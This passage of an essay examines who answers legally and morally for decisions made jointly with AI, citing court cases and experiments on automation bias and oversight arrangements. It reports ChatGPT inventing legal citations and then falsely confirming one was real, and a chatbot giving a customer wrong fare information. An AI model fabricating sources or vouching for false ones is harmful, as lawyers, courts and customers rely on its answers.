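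Designers and employers can also be responsible even if they can't predict a particular mistake. If a hospital uses a model for 1,000 patients a year and knows that it is wrong 5% of the time, it should expect about 50 wrong answers a year. Even without knowing which patients will get them, the hospital can decide what checks to require and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Those patients could reasonably blame the hospital if it made these decisions carelessly, even if the doctor did nothing wrong.

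Maximilian Kiener, another philosopher, accepts for the sake of argument that some gaps are real. He proposes that people can fill them by choosing to make themselves answerable, even after the harm has happened, much as they can create an obligation by making a promise. The careful doctor could tell the patient that she will answer for the decision, even though she doesn't deserve blame for it. This fits medicine well, since patients want someone to explain what went wrong.

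But the doctor must have a real choice. If a hospital requires doctors to accept responsibility for everything the model contributes as a condition of their jobs, they hardly accept it willingly. The hospital would be creating what Elish calls a moral crumple zone and treating the doctors' acceptance as consent. It could instead promise to answer to the patient itself, because it chose the model and decided how much time the doctor had to check it.

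## Whom does the law hold responsible for a joint decision?

A court can hold someone liable whether or not they accept responsibility. If the patient who lost a heart valve sued, the court would ask whether the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, whether she breached it, and whether the breach caused the injury. It could answer all three questions without knowing what percentage of the diagnosis came from the model. This suggests that liability usually depends on a person's role and its duties rather than on a measured share of the decision.

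When several parties are at fault, their shares of the fault can matter. In many countries, the patient can collect the full compensation from any one of them, who can then recover part of it from the others. Suppose a court put 30% of the fault on the doctor and 70% on the company that supplied the model, for a loss of $100,000. The patient could collect everything from the doctor, who could then claim $70,000 from the company. But the court would set those percentages by comparing how far the doctor and the company fell short of their duties. The model would get no percentage because it has no legal duties and no money.

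### Do lawyers and judges answer for what an AI invents?

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing to a court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law behind it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing an airline cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz had done the research, but he was not admitted to practise in that court, so Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had not read any of the cases. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000.

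LoDuca had contributed almost nothing to the filing, but he had signed it. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". He also found that both men had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the invented cases after others questioned them, so he did not fine them only for using ChatGPT.

Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. Like the consultants who asked GPT-4 to check its own work, he got a confident but largely uninformative answer. A lawyer could question a model about a citation for ten rounds and still fail to make a reasonable inquiry, when one search of a legal database would be enough.

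In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for signing a filing that cited non-existent cases. All three were liable because they had signed, but their penalties varied with what each had done. The lawyer who had used the AI program paid $3,000 and lost his permission to appear in the case. The other two, who had not checked the citations, paid $1,000 each.

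Judges also sign work drafted by others. The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that two US federal judges withdrew orders in 2025 after litigants pointed out errors. The orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who were not in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

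Both judges attributed the use of AI to someone working in their chambers. In New Jersey, a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on a securities lawsuit. Neals, the judge, wrote that the intern had broken a chambers policy against using generative AI, which he had previously given to staff only verbally. He called the release of the decision "human error". In Mississippi, a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to summarise information from the case file. Wingate (2025), the judge in that case, explained in his letter that the resulting document was a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order that keeps things as they are. Neither order went through the usual review in the judges' chambers, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

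The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which passed the judges' letters to the Senate, said that judges are accountable for all work they perform using AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). But US judges are generally immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts. The two judges had to explain themselves and correct the orders but were not liable for damages, while a lawyer who made a similar mistake could have to pay. A person's role can therefore determine both whether they must answer for a decision and what consequences they face.

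### Is a doctor safer if she follows the AI?

In a malpractice case, a court compares the doctor with a reasonably careful doctor in the same field. Courts have published few rulings about doctors who followed or rejected AI advice, so official guidance helps indicate what courts may expect. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, said in 2024 guidance that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Under that guidance, a doctor should be able to explain why she followed a recommendation, and should document her reasons if she departs from one.

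Neither following the model nor overruling it protects a doctor by itself. If the doctor had not ordered blood cultures for the feverish patient, she would probably be liable because careful doctors order them in such a case. The reason would be the same whether she had overruled the model's recommendation to order them or followed its advice not to.

If the model suggests a rare disease that few doctors would consider, and she rejects it after a sensible look at the evidence, she would have a good defence even if the model turned out to be right. Similarly, the kidney specialists who kept a wrong diagnosis despite GPT-5's correct one would not have been negligent for that reason alone.

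Doctors have a legal reason to prefer customary care even when a model is more accurate, but the standard of care can change. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court said a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a useful device. A patient could make the same argument about a hospital that refused to use a proven AI system. Courts usually give more weight to custom in medicine than in other fields, so the patient might need to show that careful doctors already used such systems.

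The standard of care also leaves some patients without compensation. The doctor who ordered every sensible test and still followed the model's wrong suggestion has breached no duty, so her patient would have no malpractice claim against her. To be compensated, the patient would have to show that someone else was at fault or that the model was a defective product.

### When does a score count as the decision?

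Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows exceptions, for instance when the person explicitly consents, and requires safeguards such as a way to have a human review the outcome. A company could try to avoid these duties by having an employee click to approve the automated result.

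A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method only in general terms. It said that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this defence on 7 December 2023. It reasoned in three steps:

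- "Decision" is a broad term and can include the calculation of a score.
- SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it was a form of profiling, which Article 22 mentions by name.
- The score significantly affected the applicant, because the German court that had referred the case found that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost every case.

The score therefore counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court warned that otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because only the lender would have a duty to explain the decision, and it might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

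The Court did not define "strongly". A lender that refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores seems to meet the test, but the answer is less clear if it refuses 60. Even a high rate could mislead, as it can with Douer and Meyer's measure, because loan officers may agree with a score without relying on it. A court would need evidence of how the officers decided, such as how long they spent on each file and whether they could see anything besides the score.

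In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees reviewed such cases. The court was not persuaded that this review was much more than symbolic, and it treated the deactivations it criticised as automated decisions. European data protection authorities likewise say in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

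A later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the agency could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the secret against the customer's rights.

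For someone refused a loan, that comparison is often more useful than a percentage share. She can learn that the result would have changed if her record had shown no missed payment, and no one has to decide how much of the refusal was due to the software.

Article 22 would probably not apply to the doctor's diagnosis because the decision was not solely automated. She questioned the model's replies, added facts and chose the tests herself. A self-automator who passed on every recommendation unread would find it much harder to argue that Article 22 did not apply.

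### Did doctors or an algorithm end the care?

A US lawsuit is more directly about who made the decision. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers, his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is now the lead plaintiff against UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth.

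The customers had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Their complaint concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. The table compares the plaintiffs' allegations, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), with the company's account in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

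| | Plaintiffs | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Who denies coverage | The program, in place of doctors | Physicians called medical directors, who do not rely on the program |
| What other staff do | Apply its rigid criteria, under threat of losing their jobs | Care coordinators, such as nurses, can approve care but cannot deny it |
| What the program is for | Determining how much care to cover | Planning a patient's discharge and helping to set dates for reviews |

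Both accounts could be partly true. Suppose two patients each need 30 days of care, and the program predicts 17 days for one and 30 for the other. A coordinator who follows the predictions reviews the first patient on day 17 and may refer the case to a medical director. If the director stops the coverage, a physician made the denial, but the program influenced which patient faced one so early. UnitedHealth says coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set the dates. If they usually accept the program's suggestion, the program could have a large effect without denying care itself.

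The company's incentives matter for the same reason. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If managers applied the target to individual patients, coordinators would have had hardly any room to disagree with the projection.

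The plaintiffs also point out that patients won over 90% of their appeals. Many reports misread this as a "90% error rate" for the program. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, or two in every 1,000 denials, according to the complaint. Those two may have had unusually strong cases, and nobody has reviewed the other 998 in the same way. The comparison with other insurers is also inconclusive. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed denials of skilled-nursing stays ended in approval, compared with 97% for requests naviHealth had processed. Such high rates are a reason to worry about denials in general, but we can infer little about nH Predict from the small difference.

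In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims and let two proceed, without having to decide whether the program was accurate. He dismissed the five because federal Medicare law already governs how insurers make coverage decisions and overrides the state laws the plaintiffs relied on. The other two are for breach of contract and for breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. The court can examine whether the company kept that promise without ruling on what Medicare should have covered.

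This case is a kind of exception to the thesis about roles and duties. Who decided matters a great deal, but only because the company made a written promise about it. Without that promise, the remaining claims would have had little basis. The wording is also open to argument because "clinical services staff" could include the nurses who act as care coordinators. If a nurse chose a review date because the program suggested it, the plaintiffs could say that the software decided, and UnitedHealth could say that a member of its clinical staff did.

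In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, how the company evaluated and paid the relevant staff, and what its internal AI Review Board did (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The order does not cover the program's source code. It cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care had more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because both arrived in 2019, it is impossible to tell from the increase alone which was responsible.

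As of early October 2026, no court has ruled on who made the decisions. The judge has not decided whether the plaintiffs can represent other customers in a class action. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the magistrate judge, Elkins (2026), set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for requesting that decision and told the parties to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

Those dates may change. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose other dates. It also let UnitedHealth change its answer to the complaint. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) sought to add the filed rate doctrine, which can stop courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The doctrine could matter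 because, according to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), one of the plaintiffs' measures of damages is how much customers overpaid for their plans.

### What does the EU AI Act require of the person in charge?

The EU AI Act sets duties in advance for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used for credit scoring and hiring. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support. The organisations must also monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six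 months.

These duties also depend on roles. A bank that gives a loan officer no time to read the applications could break Article 26 even if she makes good decisions. If the bank trains her well and gives her real authority, one bad decision wouldn't prove that it failed in its duty. The Act is based on the assumption that people can catch errors through such oversight, and experiments can test whether they do.

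Neither article is in force yet for high-risk systems. The duties for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws now start on 2 August 2028. In the meantime, a bank's customer can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

The Act also doesn't give an injured person a general right to compensation. It allows regulators to fine companies, but a claim for damages has to be made under other law. A court might treat a hospital's failure to train its staff as evidence of negligence, but the patient would still have to show that this failure led to the harm.

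### Can a company blame its AI?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation when an AI system is defective. It treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for injuries from a defect even if nobody at the company was careless. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the previous rules.

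Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because a third party also contributed to the damage. If a defective diagnostic program misled a careless doctor, the patient could claim the full loss from the manufacturer without having to separate the program's part from the doctor's. The manufacturer could then seek a contribution from the doctor under national law. Article 10 also lets a court presume a defect, or its link to the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely.

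A conversation with a chatbot raises a harder problem, because a wrong answer isn't necessarily a defect. In the 2021 *Krone* case, a reader was injured after a newspaper mistakenly advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours rather than minutes. The Court of Justice held that the incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise says that information is not a product, but it does cover software. A patient who received dangerous medical advice from a chatbot would argue that the software was faulty, while the company would compare the advice to an error in a newspaper. The patient has the better argument, because the software generates the advice and the company can change how it does so, but the courts have not yet settled the point under the new rules.

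The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A person who loses money because a program wrongly refused her a loan would have to claim compensation under a different law.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from claiming as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried a similar argument after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay, because the chatbot was part of its website.

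AB 316 doesn't make every defendant liable. A plaintiff still has to prove her case, and defendants can argue that their AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was also at fault. If someone else was also at fault, a defendant in California generally pays only its own percentage of the compensation for pain and suffering, but may owe all of the compensation for economic losses such as medical bills. A doctor with 30% of the fault could therefore owe all of the $100,000 awarded for medical bills, but only $30,000 of the $100,000 awarded for pain and suffering.

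The statute would bar a hospital from blaming its software, but it would not by itself stop the hospital from trying to blame the doctor and making her a moral crumple zone. Her best protection would be evidence about the hospital's own duties, such as a record that it gave her three minutes to check a diagnosis that needed twenty.

### Where does the human contribution matter?

Patents and copyright are an exception, because both require a human contribution. Under guidance that the US Patent and Trademark Office issued in November 2025, an inventor must be a natural person who conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. This replaced 2024 guidance that used the test for joint inventors, under which the person's contribution had to be significant. The office now treats AI as a tool, so the person doesn't have to contribute more than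 the AI did, but if no human conceived the invention, nobody can patent it. Copyright protects only what a person has authored. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image because the application listed a machine as its sole author. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that people who only write prompts generally have too little control over the output to be its authors, though they can claim their own creative changes and arrangement. A consultant who gives a model ten rounds of objections and accepts its final draft of a memo unchanged could therefore be fully liable for the memo but own little or no copyright in it.

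## How can a person still oversee an AI they decide with?

Human oversight means that a person can notice, correct or stop an AI system's mistakes. The EU AI Act assumes that trained people with enough authority can do this. That assumption is harder to rely on in cyborg-style work, because the person who should check the decision also helped to make it.

### Why is it hard to check a decision you helped to make?

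A colleague who reviews the feverish patient's case tomorrow can start from the patient's record, but the doctor starts from a conversation in which she has already accepted some of the model's points and defended some of her own. The reasoning in that conversation feels familiar to her, and she will have helped make any mistake she finds.

The model has also influenced which diagnoses she considers. If its first reply lists three diseases, she will probably spend her time ranking those three. A fourth disease that the model left out doesn't look like an error, because she sees nothing on the screen to disagree with.

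She can't keep up with the model either. Suppose it writes ten replies in twenty minutes, each with eight factual claims, and she needs a minute to check each claim against the patient's file or a reference book. Checking everything would take 80 minutes. She has to accept most of the claims unchecked, and may decide which ones to trust by how convincing they sound.

### How often do people notice a wrong answer?

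*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven puzzles. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

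| Situation | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants opened the chatbot for just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they gave that answer 80% of the time. Participants with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers than those without it (77% compared with 65%), although about half of its answers were false.

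Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from offloading, in which a person hands over a chosen piece of work, such as a sum to a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest.

The 80% makes surrender look more harmful than it was. Participants adopted the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles it got wrong (0.528 × 0.798), but their accuracy on those puzzles fell by only 14 percentage points. Many would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. If the chatbot was right exactly half the time, access to it even helped on average:

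(71.0 + 31.5) / 2 ≈ 51%, compared with 46% without it

At these rates, access to the chatbot would improve accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Surrender can therefore be a reasonable way to get answers, but it is a poor way to oversee an AI because an overseer matters most when the AI is wrong.

In the second experiment, some participants had a 30-second limit for each puzzle. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on the puzzles the chatbot got wrong was 12% with the time limit and 20% without.

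The third experiment paid some participants for right answers and told them immediately whether each answer was correct. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants who got neither payment nor feedback. But their accuracy still fell by about 19 points, from 64% without the chatbot to 46% when it was available and wrong. Accuracy fell by about 12 points for the other participants, who were less accurate without the chatbot to begin with.

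These puzzles had little at stake, and copying an answer is closer to self-automation than to cyborg-style work. But cyborgs can also be misled, since some of the consultants who questioned GPT-4 became convinced of a wrong answer.

### Do people trust AI too much or too little?

Evidence suggests that automation bias gets worse as machines get better. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Mollick's account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters evaluated 44 job applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a milder version among people checking facts, who spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was completely uncertain.

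In other experiments, people gave the AI too little weight. The radiologists in the earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did this, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfake videos. People who disagreed with the AI usually kept their own answer, whether or not it was right.

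| Situation | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, after opening the chatbot | 93% | 80% |
| Puzzles with payment and feedback, after opening the chatbot | 92% | 58% |
| Ten datasets, after disagreeing with the AI | 34% | 20% |

The puzzle solvers followed the AI far more often than the people in the ten datasets, but neither group was good at telling right advice from wrong. The gap between the two columns is 13 points in the first row and 14 in the last. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the puzzle solvers chose when to open the chatbot and may not have had an answer of their own yet. Still, they suggest why a general warning about AI has limited value, since someone who becomes more suspicious of all advice will also reject more of the good advice.

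Payment and feedback together widened the gap to 34 points, which is encouraging. The experiment introduced both at once, so we can't tell which helped. Feedback would also be much harder to provide at work. A doctor may not learn that her diagnosis was wrong until weeks later, if at all.

### Does the ability to check an AI fade?

An overseer also needs to be good at the task without the AI's help. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The doctors' centres had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it.

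According to The Decoder, the study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the centres adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this six-point fall, and reports that the link with AI remained when the analysis accounted for patients' age and sex.

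The researchers Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had thought there might be a small effect, but they saw a clear fall at several centres and among most of the doctors. They found this especially notable because every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so another change at the same time could explain part of the fall. The patients examined without AI may also have differed in ways the analysis missed. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the result.

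The doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. The researchers suggest that people who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. A doctor could recover quickly from a lapse of attention once she knew about it, but she would need retraining to regain a lost skill. Over a three-month follow-up, a lapse of attention is at least as plausible as a loss of skill in someone who has done thousands of examinations.

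Experts who commented on the study called for regular practice without AI. This could preserve skill, although the study doesn't show how much practice would be enough. It would also lead to more errors. If AI raises a doctor's accuracy from 70% to 80% and she does every tenth case without it, her average falls to 79%, and the extra errors affect the patients in those cases. A hospital could avoid most of these errors by letting her reach her own answer first, then showing her the AI's answer before she acts.

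Practice without AI also lets a hospital measure whether its doctors are getting worse, but only if it pools their results. The hospital would need about 820 examinations from before the change and 820 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in a single doctor. The 19 doctors in the study averaged 76 examinations each across both periods.

### What if a second person settles the disagreements?

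A good arrangement for working with AI should produce accurate decisions, leave a record of who judged what, and cost no more than the improvement is worth.

Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers.
2. If they agree, their answer becomes the decision.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

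They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises one person who makes the final decision. They used judgements that people in the ten datasets had already made without AI, rather than running a new trial. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people and worked out what each pair would have decided with the AI.

The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled improvement was about 4.5 points. When the AI also explained its advice, the tree still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all on a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people without help were barely better than chance.

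The two arrangements differ in how they handle disagreements. The table applies the average rates that Berger and colleagues report to 1,000 cases.

| Disagreement | Cases | Right with AI as adviser | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| All disagreements | 340 | 175 | 210 |

The tree does better overall because the AI is right in most disagreements, and a second person with no answer to defend sides with the AI more often. But accepting the AI's answer every time would also have settled 210 cases correctly. On these averages, the tree is more accurate than an advised person but no more accurate than the AI alone. The tree did improve on the AI in datasets where advised people were already more accurate than the AI.

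The second row shows the more serious problem for oversight. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, an advised person kept the right answer 80% of the time. In the tree, the second person chose the right answer only 47% of the time, presumably because a case that misleads an AI often misleads people too. The tree made better decisions overall but corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes. The second people in this simulation didn't know that anyone had disagreed. In a real hospital they would know, and might examine the case more carefully.

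The tree leaves an excellent record, with up to three separate answers for each case. It also takes more human work, since it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A hospital with 1,000 scans would need 1,220 to 1,490 human readings instead of 1,000. Some of the gain over a single advised person may come from that extra work.

A hospital could keep the cost down by giving most cases to junior staff and saving senior staff for disagreements. The least accurate third of people did 17 points better than with AI advice when their second person was one of the most accurate, but about one point worse when it was another low performer.

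### Should the person answer first?

In a simpler arrangement, only one person is needed. She writes down her own judgement, consults the AI, and then decides. The doctor would only need to write a single line with her estimates.

Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion doesn't guarantee a better decision. The kidney specialists did this with GPT-5 and still kept about half of the wrong answers its suggestions could have corrected. A doctor may find it harder to change her mind once she has committed to an answer.

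The fact-checking experiment suggests that collecting people's judgements may add little accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a formula using both the AI's probability and the participant's own estimate would have been right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best arrangement without such a formula. However, participants had already seen the AI's probability when they gave their estimates, so their judgements were not independent of it.

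The better reason for answering first is that it gives the doctor something to compare with her final decision. If she ends up much surer of a heart-valve infection than she was at first, she can ask what changed her mind. If it was the pulled tooth, she has learned something about the patient, but if the model only repeated its answer more forcefully, she should go back to her first estimate. Writing down that estimate takes her less than a minute and lets a reviewer ask the same question later.

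### Which cases should people see at all?

People's time might be better spent on the cases that are difficult for an AI. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by asking participants whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true, adjusted so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

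The researchers used results from a first group of 1,501 people to predict which arrangements would do best. They then tested five arrangements on another 2,000 people, each of whom judged eight statements under every arrangement.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, who see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
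| People, who see only a low, middle or high probability | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |

In the most accurate arrangement, the AI decided on statements when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. People did worse than the AI on those statements, even when they could see its probability, because they trusted their own information too much. They did better on the uncertain ones, and were right about 62% of the time when the AI's probability was 50%.

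Sending people only the uncertain statements was therefore more accurate than having them judge everything, and took less than half the time. Showing them the AI's probability on those statements added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. This is strong evidence against having a person and an AI share every case, at least for quick true-or-false judgements. The participants couldn't discuss a statement with the AI, and the researchers leave studying unstructured conversation to future work.

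Each decision belongs to either the AI or a person, so the record of who decided is clear. But nobody oversees the cases where the AI is confident, because nobody looks at them. Suppose an AI decides 8,000 of 10,000 cases and gets 5% of those wrong, which makes 400 mistakes. If people checked a random one in 20 of the AI's decisions, they would find about 20 of those mistakes. This would be enough to notice if the AI was getting worse, but most of the patients or customers affected would get no help.

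A better AI also weakens the case for involving people. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement would still send people a substantial share of statements, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. An organisation that kept people involved would then need a reason other than accuracy, such as having someone who can answer to the person affected.

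### What if each side does different parts of the work?

Pairs that divided the labour, as centaurs do, did better on average in the pooled experiments, and dividing the work leaves a record of who did what. This takes little extra effort, but someone has to know in advance which parts the AI does well, and the consultants with the brand case couldn't easily tell.

Errors can also pass from one part of the work to the next. If a model summarises the patient's record and leaves out the tooth, the doctor making the diagnosis will reason carefully from incomplete facts, even though she appears to be in control. She can oversee the AI's part only if she sometimes reads the original record, so some duplication is worthwhile where a mistake would be serious.

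### Does a signature give oversight, or only a name to blame?

Software teams face this problem because AI can write code much faster than people can read it. In *Cognitive Surrender* (2026), the software engineer Osmani describes the danger as the point when the AI's output "quietly becomes your output" and nothing seems left to check. He thinks most engineers reach that point without noticing. This is one engineer's opinion, but it matches what Shaw and Nave saw with puzzles.

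The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accepts code written with AI, but contributors should name the AI tool in an "Assisted-by" line. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. That person must also review the AI's code and take full responsibility for it.

The "Assisted-by" line shows later readers that an AI was involved, but not which choices it made. If a tool turns out to make a particular mistake, the line could help them find other changes made with that tool. The signature makes a person answerable for the code, but she may have accepted it without understanding it. The kernel's maintainers provide the stronger check, since they examine a change before accepting it and usually had no part in writing it.

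In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would go further after a series of outages and require a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon disputed how large a part AI had played in the outages. The reported rule brings in a second person who is more experienced and didn't take part in the exchange with the AI.

Whether that person oversees anything depends on her workload. Suppose a senior engineer approves changes for five colleagues, each of whom submits two a day, and a careful review takes half an hour. She needs five hours a day for reviews. If AI doubles her colleagues' output, she needs ten, so she will have to delay changes, ask for help or start approving changes she hasn't read. If she approves changes without reading them, the company gets very little oversight, and she becomes a "moral crumple zone", the person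 who can be blamed when something goes wrong.

A signature can still improve oversight if it makes people more careful. Participants in the puzzle experiment rejected more wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy. But they also learned immediately whether they were right, and signing makes an engineer responsible without providing that feedback.

A company could test how reliable its reviewers' approvals are by inserting known mistakes into a test copy of its software and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they miss most of the mistakes, the company should give them more time or fewer changes to review. It should also check what happens to reviewers who reject changes, because a reviewer who gets into trouble for every delay isn't free to refuse, even with the formal authority to do so.

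### What would separation lose?

Keeping the person and the AI apart has a serious drawback. Suppose the doctor and the model had judged the feverish patient separately, from a history that didn't mention the tooth, and both had diagnosed tuberculosis. The hybrid confirmation tree would have accepted the diagnosis because they agreed. The conversation led to the right diagnosis because a question from the model reminded the doctor of the tooth, which neither of them had taken into account.

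If the person and the AI make the same mistake, none of the arrangements that keep their answers separate can correct it. Someone who has argued about a case for twenty minutes may also understand it better than a colleague who gives it a quick second look. These benefits of discussion are most likely when the facts are incomplete and the possible answers are open-ended, as in diagnosis or product design. The fact-checking experiment and the confirmation tree both used yes-or-no questions, so they were unlikely to show these benefits.

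The defence has limits, because a printed checklist could also have included a question about recent dental work, and every patient would have been asked it. Defenders of joint work would have to show that conversation uncovers more of these forgotten facts than a checklist does, and that it removes more errors than it introduces.

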